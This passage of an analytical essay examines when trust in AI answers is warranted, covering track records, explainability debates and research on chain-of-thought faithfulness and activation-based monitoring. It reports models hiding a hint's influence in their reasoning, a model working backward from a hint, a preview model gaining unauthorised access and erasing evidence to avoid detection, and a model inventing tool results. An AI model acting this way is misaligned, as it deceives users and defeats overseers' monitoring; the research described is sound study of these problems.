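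This argument would also rule out believing thermometers and websites, which don't care about truth either. Yet Magnus is happy to believe an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. The website deserves belief because it is connected to the facts, presumably through a stock database. Chatbots can be connected to facts too. The Claude model that added 36 and 59, for example, was computing the sum and not just imitating sentences about sums. A link to a leaflet can also give an answer some of the leaflet's authority, if the leaflet supports the answer.

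A plausible style probably can't be made a reliable sign of expertise again. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they tend to learn both together. A language model's training breaks that correlation, so expert prose is no longer a sign of expert knowledge. Showing a page of the model's reasoning doesn't restore the correlation if it merely adds more expert prose.

Readers can still reject an answer when its content is implausible. ChatGPT once attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to James, Popper and Lewis, and a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that the names don't match. But Magnus argues that readers can't safely accept whatever sounds sensible, because the chatbot does not distinguish a guess from an assertion. Stated confidence could restore this distinction if the figures fall when the system is guessing.

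Magnus also discusses testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, believing it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though in AI research the word usually means that stated confidence matches accuracy. The method works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. But ChatGPT could answer well about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then write several paragraphs of errors about a related but obscure thesis. When asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information, so the earlier questions had made its answer worse. Published error rates would be a better test than a few questions from one user, but Magnus warns that accuracy varies with the topic, the wording and the version. The patient therefore needs error rates for questions like hers,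 from the version she is using.

The remaining method is to consult several sources. According to Magnus, asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and anyone willing to consult traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot. But Magnus underrates how much work it is to find the right page. If the chatbot finds a leaflet that names both medicines, the patient can read the relevant line in a minute.

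Magnus concludes that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. This is a sensible rule for newcomers, but it would also rule out trust by an experienced pharmacist who hesitates over a chatbot's wrong answers without knowing why.

### If reliance is all there is

Viehoff suggests that if everyone shared one concept of trust and understood how they were using it, it would not matter much whether it covered machines. In practice people don't share one, and Viehoff notes that defenders of a narrow concept, which excludes machines, overlook a drawback. If the concept of trust doesn't apply to machines, distrust doesn't either, and people lose a familiar way of objecting to them.

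The patient faces the same decision whether we call it trust or reliance. Even if she can only rely on the system, she can do so for a good reason or a bad one. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his walks without any goodwill on his part, and whether they were wise to do so depended on how regular the walks were and whether they would have noticed a change. The causal test for warranted trust applies unchanged to reliance. The test is whether she would still take the tablet on the system's word if the system were bad at questions like hers.

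## Whether warranted trust requires knowing how the answer was reached

The patient could have good reason to trust the answer about her medicines because she can follow how the system reached it, or because she knows how often the system is right about such questions. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic if it comes from observing how a system reasons, and extrinsic if it comes from evidence of how well the system performs. People trust doctors in both ways. They may trust one doctor for citing respectable studies and another for a long history of correct diagnoses.

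For intrinsic trust, the user must understand the system's true reasoning process, and that process must match her idea of good reasoning about the question. A small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, is easy to understand. But a patient who knows no pharmacology can't tell which questions should be in the chart, so understanding it gives her no reason to trust it. Even a little knowledge can help a lot, though. She may be unable to follow a clinical study but still see that it comes from a respectable source and that its conclusion matches what the doctor told her.

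Extrinsic trust is warranted only if both the system and its evaluation are trustworthy. The test cases must resemble the ones the user will bring to the system, and the examiners' answers must be correct. The score must also measure what she trusts the system to do. She could get such evidence from a test set, results in everyday use or an expert who has examined the system.

If warranted trust required the intrinsic route, hardly any patient could have it.

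### The argument that trust needs explanations

Many people think that it does require something like the intrinsic route. In the Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an Australian radio interview, the philosopher Sam Baron discusses a government policy from September 2024 that treats low public trust as an obstacle to using AI and recommends making its use explainable. The reasoning behind such recommendations might run as follows:

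1. Trust in a system is warranted only if there is good reason to expect the system to do what people trust it to do.
2. Past success is not a good enough reason, because a system can succeed for reasons that will not hold next time.
3. Only knowledge of how the system reaches its answers can rule this out.
4. Nobody has this knowledge about a system that nobody can explain.
5. So trust in an unexplainable system is not warranted.

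The requirement to know how an answer was reached also has a moral version, which applies to the kinds of trust that require goodwill. Someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat out of goodwill needs some understanding of the friend's motives.

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) finds it plausible that some kinds of trust require explanations, but argues that those kinds don't suit AI. In the interview, he gives the familiar reason that current AI systems can't have goodwill toward anyone. In his view, more modest kinds of trust do suit AI. One is relying on a system without constantly questioning whether to. Another is giving it authority over a decision, as people give a lawyer power of attorney, and expecting it to work as its makers said it would. Baron thinks good evidence of past performance is enough for both.

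His example is an alien device that someone finds in a field. It suggests recipes, and over time she learns that they match her tastes extremely well. Baron thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to rely on the device, even if nobody could explain, even in principle, how it works. An explanation would make relying on it easier, but she doesn't strictly need one.

Ning Fan disagrees in a reply titled *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems on a sound inductive basis, whereas Fan holds that opacity disqualifies these systems as objects of trust. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

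Robertson seems right if trustworthiness is mainly an ability, because the alien device would suggest equally good recipes whether or not anyone could explain it. But a lot depends on what counts as a "sound inductive basis". Baron can answer the claim that past success is never enough, since it often is, but he has a weaker answer to someone who asks how the finder knows which future recipes her experience covers.

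Explanations also have uses that Baron's argument does not challenge. Baron himself raises the case of a welfare agency that tells someone she owes it money and can add only that an AI system worked it out. She can't tell what to dispute. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that explanations support warranted trust among the people such decisions affect. These people may need a justification of the decision more than an account of how it was reached, a distinction that *Justifiability and AI* develops.

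### Computational reliabilism

Scientists faced a similar problem with computer simulations before chatbots existed. A large simulation takes far more steps than anyone could check, a condition the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. If justified belief in a result required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe what a simulation of an epidemic predicts.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reply with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good next cup more likely, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not.

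The view needs some way to tell which simulations are reliable without following their steps. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy both with a model of individual people and with a model of populations linked by travel.
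- The history of the methods, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts have idiosyncrasies.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and groups the indicators of reliability into three types, which concern an algorithm's technical performance, how well it incorporates scientific knowledge, and whether it survives debate, testing and replication by the relevant communities. None is decisive alone, and their weight varies with the algorithm and its purpose.

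Durán uses a 2016 study to show why technical performance isn't enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting to quirks of the training photos. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because what makes someone a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the science of crime supports identifying criminals by their faces.

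Durán is surely right about the network, but the case damages transparency less than he suggests. He correctly argues that citing the network's inner workings to justify its output would be circular. However, those workings could still give people a reason to reject the output. If the network relied on the curve of the mouth, for instance, a critic could ask whether one group had simply smiled more. Durán concedes in a footnote that an explanation might show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant.

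A belief can also be justified in this sense without the trust behind it being warranted. On Goldman's simple version, if a patient believes whatever any chatbot tells her, her belief is justified whenever the chatbot happens to be reliable. Durán and Formanek partly address this by requiring researchers to have reasons to think their verification methods are reliable, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The indicators matter for the patient only if they affect whether she trusts the system, perhaps through a pharmacist who has read the evaluations.

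### Experts who can't fully explain themselves

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that evidence of reliability doesn't establish that anyone can answer for an AI system's results. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check. On a widely held view, this dependence requires trust between people who can answer for what they do, not just reliance. If a research team uses an opaque AI system, Koskinen argues, nobody understands the system well enough to answer for its results.

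Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that this standard for responsibility is too strict. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they often don't know why he did it. Researchers don't have full access to their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters proposes requiring only that developers be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

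Koskinen answered that someone must at least be able to describe, on request, the criteria behind a classification, because classifying often involves moral choices. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a second reply from 2024, Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. She points to plaques in one region of the brain scan and mentions her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. Her colleagues would accept this as strong support, although she can't be certain that the plaques were all that influenced her. Peters thinks explanation tools can offer similar support for an opaque system by highlighting the features that affected its output and reporting its training and accuracy.

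Peters and Koskinen are closer than they sound. Peters denies that reliability is enough, and wants developers to supply explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to what the system does. He rejects the demand for full transparency, and the neuroradiologist example is a very good reason to reject it. Koskinen's point about moral choices is harder to answer. If a team sorts thousands of posts into abusive and acceptable ones, critics can ask for its rule, argue about it and get the team to apply a better one. Peters accepts that people can change their later conduct to match their explanations in a way that current explanation tools can't, but replies that developers can make the corrections instead. *Of opaque oracles* also argues against Koskinen, using AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample from actual science.

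Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust has never required transparency. People trust other people, and handlers trust dogs, without seeing into their minds. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Wood thinks familiarity works similarly with machines, as when a tank commander senses that something is wrong with the vehicle. But he notes that owners are not always as good at predicting what a pet will do as they are at sensing when something is wrong with it. Familiarity may therefore increase felt trust faster than it improves judgement.

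The comparison also leaves out how much people know about each other in general. A pharmacist may be unable to say why a prescription looks wrong to her, but her colleagues know what her training involved, and they have a lifetime's experience of how human skills carry over from ordinary cases to slightly odd ones, so they can infer a lot from a fairly short record. They have much less background knowledge about a language model, which may answer one question expertly and fail at a very similar one. The example of experts who can't explain their judgments therefore shows that warranted trust doesn't require full transparency, but it doesn't show that an equally good record supports equal trust in an AI system.

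### A 99% record and a new kind of case

Suppose a system has correctly answered 9,900 of 10,000 questions about combining medicines. The next question comes from a patient whose kidneys have failed, so her body removes many medicines slowly. How much can she infer from that record about whether the system's answer to her will be correct?

If her question were a random draw from the same mix as the past ones, she could be very confident that the system's chance of answering it correctly is close to 99%. But suppose only 50 of the 10,000 past questions concerned patients with kidney failure. The system could have got all 50 wrong and still scored 99%, provided it made only 50 mistakes on the other 9,950. It could also have got all 50 right. On a kidney ward where a fifth of the questions concern such patients, its accuracy might therefore be anywhere from about 80% to nearly perfect.

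A patient who judges AI systems by their overall record would trust one that is useless on kidney failure as much as one that is excellent on it, if their records were the same. So her trust may be unwarranted when she asks about kidney failure, even if it is warranted for ordinary questions.

Counting the 50 questions separately would help, but 50 is a small sample. If the system got 48 right, its estimated accuracy for patients like her would be 96%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. There may be no past cases for a medicine that regulators approved last week.

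Something similar seems to have happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to Durán, it succeeded in the US market, although reports suggest that some claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. Patients care about that tendency, but a track record is direct evidence of it only for the kinds of cases it contains. Similarly, a thousand delicious recipes from Baron's alien device don't show that the next one is safe for a guest with a nut allergy.

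Knowing the process could help here. Suppose researchers establish that the system works out how the body removes each medicine and lowers the safe dose when the kidneys work poorly. Someone who knows pharmacology would have a reason to expect good answers about kidney failure, even without past cases. If researchers find instead that the system looks for the most similar question in a store of answers about healthy adults, that person should distrust it on this question despite the 99%. The process can also reveal that a case is new. A pharmacist who sees that the system never took a patient's kidneys into account would know that they matter, even if the patient doesn't.

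Even so, a test on 500 questions about kidney failure would usually be better evidence than a description of the process, which may be incomplete and which only an expert can assess. Understanding the process is most valuable when such a test would come too late, or when mistakes are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The claim that only knowledge of the process can rule out luck as the explanation for a good record is too strong. People can have warranted trust without any explanation for the kinds of questions a good evaluation covers. For other questions, they need another reason to expect the same performance, and for a new medicine, understanding the process may be the only reason available in time.

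### When honest parties can't explain

Explanations may also be unavailable even when the explainer and the listener are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, as Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) prove in a formal model in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*.

The model treats explaining as a search. The explainer knows N_R concepts, including the one she wants to explain, and shares N_K of them with the listener, but neither knows which ones they share. At each step she tries one concept. If the listener knows it too, she can build from it to the new idea, and the explanation succeeds. When all of her concepts connect to each other, which is the easiest case, the expected number of attempts is

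E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

An explainer who knows 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener needs about 27 attempts on average, or about 100 if they share only two. If the amount of shared knowledge stays the same, explaining gets harder as the explainer knows more.

Each attempt takes time, and a failure can suggest that the two have little in common. Suppose they start out thinking every amount of overlap is equally likely. The first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, but if it fails, the chance for the next falls to about 1 in 3. If the time each attempt takes is worth 40% as much as a successful explanation, they should stop after one failure, even if they share dozens of concepts. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining to a doctor a diagnostic system that combines many decision trees. The engineer could usefully compare it to getting second opinions,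 but might start with the mathematics and run out of time.

They conclude that trust may have to come before explanation, and may sometimes have to replace it permanently. Wood reaches a related conclusion differently, arguing that an explanation only helps people who already trust the system and its explanations to some degree.

The model probably exaggerates the difficulty for chatbots, because the listener in it can't guide the search. A user can tell a chatbot that she is a nurse, or ask what a word means, and each further attempt takes her little effort. More importantly, a failed explanation is no evidence that the system deserves trust, and the patient can still decline the tablet. Truong and colleagues recognise that people may fall back on misplaced trust, and they recommend that developers build verifiable track records in specific domains, as calculators have for arithmetic.

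They also point out that trust is an inferior substitute for explanation, because people can't adapt knowledge that they haven't connected to anything else they know. The patient may be able to work out whether she can take a second tablet at midnight if she understands why the two medicines are safe together, but if she has only trusted the answer "yes, at the usual doses", she will have to ask again.

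## Whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning that produced the answer

Displayed reasoning can serve as evidence about the system or as an argument for the answer. To be evidence about the system, it has to be faithful, which means that it reports what actually produced the answer. An argument has to be sound and the reader has to be able to check it, but it doesn't matter where it came from. For example, an explanation can let the patient work out whether a second tablet at midnight is safe even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer.

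Suppose someone asks a system whether 2,047 is prime, and the system in effect guesses "no" at random. When she asks why, it writes that 23 × 89 = 2,047. This is false as an account of how the system got its answer, because the multiplication played no part in it, but it still proves that 2,047 is not prime and is easy to check by hand. She can now be certain about 2,047, but she has no more reason than before to trust an unsupported "no" about the next number.

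Now suppose another system answers that 2,047 is prime, and gives a trace in which it checks that the number is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't divisible by 3. If those checks produced the answer, the trace is faithful but the argument is bad. A reader who knows what a prime number is can see that the system stopped checking too soon, so she has good reason to doubt both this answer and its other answers about primes.

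In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four conditions for a trace (researchers usually call it a "chain of thought") to be faithful. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the trace must include every causally important factor, though not every computation. The reasoning must also be sound. They accept that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but they still count it among the jointly necessary conditions. It seems better to drop it, because the argument about 2,047 was faithful even though it was bad.

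Many researchers assume that the reasoning a model shows is the reasoning that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% treated the reasoning traces as accounts of what the model was doing internally. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

### Planting a hint

A common test of faithfulness is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint very probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

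Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues recount that the models' written reasoning never mentioned the ordering and defended the wrong answers in detail. Those models are now obsolete. They reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to, whereas developers train newer "reasoning models" to do so before answering.

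In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning traces. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) puts the rate in the same experiments below 20%. By any of these figures, most traces did not mention the hint. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, though it used only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user.

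The patient could easily give the system a hint by accident. If she writes "My sister says these are fine together, is that right?", the system may answer yes because of her sister's opinion, then write a page about how the liver breaks down each medicine without mentioning that the opinion affected its answer.

Researchers at Anthropic gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

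Hint tests use artificial hints, and Zaman and Srivastava have cautioned that the tests can overstate how unfaithful traces are. For example, a model might narrow the options to two on its own and use the hint only to choose between them. A trace that omits the hint would then be incomplete but mostly true.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything. One sign is a pair of contradictory answers. If a model answers yes both to "Is medicine A stronger than medicine B?" and to "Is medicine B stronger than medicine A?", and supports each yes with different reasoning, then at least one set of reasons probably didn't produce the answer. Another sign is an error that the model corrects without saying so. For example, a trace may give the longest side of a triangle as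 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides. Reasoning models did better in this study too, but they were not entirely faithful.

### Changing the steps

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the trace. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, put mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning probably wasn't needed to produce it.

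Jia and Mu used a version of this method to find out when the reasoning trace affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. An alteration might change a 2 into a 7, or assert a wrong answer with great confidence. The table shows how often the altered step led the model to a wrong answer.

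| Model | School maths problems | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (7 billion) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma nearly always got the school problems right despite the mistake, usually without commenting on it, but it often got hard problems wrong. The kind of alteration mattered much less than the difficulty of the problem. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of change in school problems. The same pattern appeared among the knowledge questions, which share a single format. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

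Some of these figures are probably too high. When two people checked a random sample by hand, they found a rate of 24% for hard reasoning questions, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The rate was still higher than for the other two kinds of question. The DeepSeek model, which had training in reasoning, resisted altered steps much better and didn't fit the pattern neatly. All three models are also small by current standards.

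Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring AI systems by reading their traces. They conclude that on easy tasks the trace has little to do with the answer, and that on hard tasks the model follows a mistake before a monitor can step in. The problem with hard tasks is less worrying for a user, who reads the trace after the model has finished but before she acts. If a wrong step produced the wrong answer, she can find that step in the trace. The problem with easy tasks still affects her. Whether two very common medicines can be taken together may be an easy question for a large model. She could then find a mistake in the trace although the answer is right, or find no mistake although the model reached the answer another way.

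Jia and Mu state that the method tests only whether the trace influences the answer, not whether the trace describes the model's internal computation. A model could solve an easy problem internally and also write an accurate account of the solution, and altering the account would then not change the answer.

### Picking out the steps that mattered

Even when a trace does influence the answer, a reader may not know which parts of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this step by step. They stopped a model at each point in its trace and had it continue 50 times from there, counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

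A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text before the step, and Q(s, a) is the probability once the model has added the step.

Reading a reasoning step isn't enough to tell whether it affected the answer. In two steps from one geometry problem, the model considered whether it had made a mistake, and the steps read almost alike. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second led the model to a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with large effects are rare. In the smallest model tested, with its extended reasoning switched off, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

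Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps in a reasoning trace from its text, and even the best models did poorly. Models trained for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but on traces that ended in a right answer they scored only 10–20% of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

People seem to be poor at telling which steps in an AI's reasoning trace influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked readers to identify these steps, and they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where readers largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

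Du and colleagues also used their measure to study hints. They gave a small model stories about everyday conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that mattered. With a hint towards one answer, only 15% did, because the model was nearly certain from the start to give that answer, whatever it went on to write.

These results are a problem for a reader who wants to learn from the trace how the system decided. They matter less for a reader who treats the trace as an argument, because a step can be essential to an argument and have no importance on this measure. Du and colleagues point out that a strong model working through a logical formula may reliably get each part right. Writing down one of those parts then doesn't raise the model's chance of success, even though the conclusion depends on it. Readers might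 still be able to tell which steps the conclusion needs, and whether those steps are true, without knowing which ones influenced the model.

### Reading the activity behind the trace

If traces are unreliable reports, researchers could try to read the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey gives two reasons why Anthropic now considers this more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but it says these tools are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

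Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words and have proved useful in investigations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain access rights it didn't have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of the model's activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

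Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether such descriptions can reveal that a hint misled the model, which traces often fail to do. They showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Sometimes the model chose the wrong option because of the square, and sometimes it would have been wrong anyway. The researchers distinguished these cases by removing the square. A second model then read a description of the first model's activations and judged which had happened. Improving the tool raised its scores on most other tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case translating them better won't help.

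Another of their tests is closer to the patient's situation. They gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied a lot between training runs, so the method isn't reliable enough to depend on yet. But if a system wrote that it had consulted the leaflet for both medicines, while a description of its activations referred to a made-up leaflet, a warning beside the answer would help the patient far more than another page of reasoning.

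The descriptions can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what a model will do but also include more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training method that slows the growth of these details while keeping most of the benefit, and Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims with a short final phase of training that rewards true ones. Describing every token of a long trace also takes too much computation.

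Another approach is to train a detector that classifies traces as faithful or unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built one on the Jacobian lens, a technique from Anthropic for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. (Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since reported an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates* (2026).) The detector's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on faithful and on unfaithful traces so that guessing scores 0.5, averaged about 0.75 with one model and 0.74 with another. A language model that read only the text of the first model's traces scored between 0.44 and 0.67, depending on the questions, so the internal activity contains information that the text lacks.

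A score of 0.75 is modest. If a detector is right about 75% of faithful traces and 75% of unfaithful ones, a verdict of "faithful" has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises even odds that a trace is faithful to 3 to 1. A slightly simpler version of the detector scored only 0.60 on a set of biology questions, which would give a ratio of 1.5.

Even a perfect detector would tell the patient only how the system reached "yes", and not whether "yes" is right.

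### Showing why an answer is right

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that an AI system does more to earn trust by showing why its decision is correct than by showing how it reached that decision. They imagine a system in which an opaque part makes recommendations and a second part writes an argument for each one. The argument may have nothing to do with how the first part works.

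In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years but would take away his enjoyment of food, and he sees little point in living without that. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which is correlated with several things that do matter in his case. A faithful explanation would mention his ethnicity, which might lead Dave to reject good advice. A justification would mention how much food means to him, which Susan had overlooked.

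The example is persuasive, and would be even if the recommendation were wrong. If Dave didn't care about food, he would see at once that the argument rested on a false premise, because he knows his own preferences better than anyone. He would be much less able to spot a false premise about how his tumour was likely to respond to treatment.

Their loan example is harder for them. A bank's system rejects Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, and the stated reason is that his score is below 720. White applicants in similar circumstances get a loan unless they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each justification looks fine on its own. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an auditor could find the inconsistency by comparing the justifications across many cases, without looking inside the system. That seems right if the auditor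 has those cases, but Sam has only his own letter, which contains nothing he could object to.

Muralidharan and Savulescu also consider an objection based on reliability. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives arguments for its answers. If they disagree, it seems obvious that one should follow A, so B's arguments would make no difference. They answer that it depends on the content of B's argument, because A is wrong in 1% of cases and B may have given a reason to think that this is one of them.

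A reader needs a strong reason to side with B when it disagrees with A. Suppose both systems answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Only A will be right on 1,980 of them, and only B on 80, so when they disagree, the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of A. (If they never made a mistake on the same question, the odds would still be 20 to 1.) Suppose the reader then examines B's arguments and accepts 90% of those for right answers. For an accepted argument to make B more likely to be right than A, she must also reject more than 96% of those for wrong answers.

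Sometimes the argument is easy to check. Suppose A tells the patient that she can take both medicines, and B tells her that she can't, because both contain paracetamol and their usual doses together would exceed the daily limit. She can read the ingredients on the boxes and the limit on the leaflet. If they confirm what B said, she should follow B, despite A's much better record. If B argues instead that one medicine slows the breakdown of the other in the liver, she can't tell a good version of the argument from a bad one. She would accept both about equally often, so the argument has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for her, and she should follow A.

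Muralidharan and Savulescu are right that an argument written after the fact can justify going against a more reliable system. Their case depends on a reader who can check the argument, and they know that many readers can't. A plausible but bad argument might convince people to accept a wrong answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu make three replies to this objection.

First, they say that whether an argument justifies an answer is a separate question from whether people can recognise that it does. This is true, but it doesn't help the patient. If she can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one, the sound argument may justify the answer in the abstract without giving her any better reason to believe it.

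They also say that developers can build systems that are reliable and also give reasons, and that a more reliable system will produce fewer bad arguments because it will give fewer wrong answers. That would certainly make the patient safer, but only because the system is more accurate. She would be just as safe if it gave no reasons, and greater accuracy would not help her spot the bad arguments that remain.

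Their last reply is that people are better at finding errors in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones, which is why scientists have peer review. This is probably true, and it is a good reason for Susan to read the system's argument before she settles on chemotherapy. However, peer reviewers are experts in the subject, and the patient may be bad at both tasks. She could also follow the 99% system or wait for the pharmacy to open, rather than work out the pharmacology herself.

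All three replies depend on Muralidharan and Savulescu's claim that any argument for a wrong decision must contain some mistake of fact or reasoning. They also cite evidence that language models invent more when asked to defend a falsehood. If so, bad arguments should contain more errors for an expert to catch. But they count leaving out a relevant fact as a mistake, and a reader can't see an omission on the page. In an argument about a patient whose kidneys have failed, every sentence could be true of healthy adults. The reader would have to know already that kidneys matter to notice that the argument never mentions them.

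## Explanations that persuade without informing

Even a reader who knows that kidneys matter can miss the omission if the argument feels complete and she stops looking for mistakes. Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* gives an account of why people stop. The essay is about conspiracy theories and bureaucratic statistics, not AI, but his account fits AI explanations rather well.

Nguyen separates understanding from the feeling of clarity that usually comes with it. Someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts connect, and can use that to make predictions, sort new cases and explain the subject to others. A subject can feel clear to someone who can do none of this. The feeling is still useful, because people have to decide how to spend their money and whom to vote for long before they could investigate either question fully, and they need some rough sign that they have thought enough.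 Nguyen hypothesizes that people often use the feeling of clarity as that sign, and investigate further only when they are confused.

One part of clarity is fluency, the ease with which people process information. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept a statement if they have met it before or if the font is easy to read. This habit is reasonable, because people often find a subject easy to think about when they have experience with it. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that fluency is a good guide to truth as long as a person encounters more true statements than false ones. But anyone who can make false statements easy to process can exploit the habit.

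A more ambitious manipulator can imitate the whole experience of understanding, including the pleasure of seeing facts fit together and the sense of being able to explain anything new. A conspiracy theory offers both, since it can explain even why experts reject it. Its inventor has an advantage over an honest teacher, whose account has to fit the facts, because the theory only has to seem right until the listener stops checking. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. Nguyen thinks grades and citation counts have a similar effect, although institutions adopt them for good administrative reasons.

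An AI explanation could easily trigger this feeling of clarity. It uses familiar textbook prose, connects the facts to the answer, and arrives before the reader has had time to be confused. If the patient reads that her two medicines leave the body by different routes, the answer "yes" seems to make sense whether or not the statement is true. Nguyen presents the account only as a plausible hypothesis, but it yields a testable prediction about AI. If explanations work mainly by making answers feel clear, people who see them should accept more answers and ask fewer questions, whether or not the answers are right.

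### Fewer questions, more agreement

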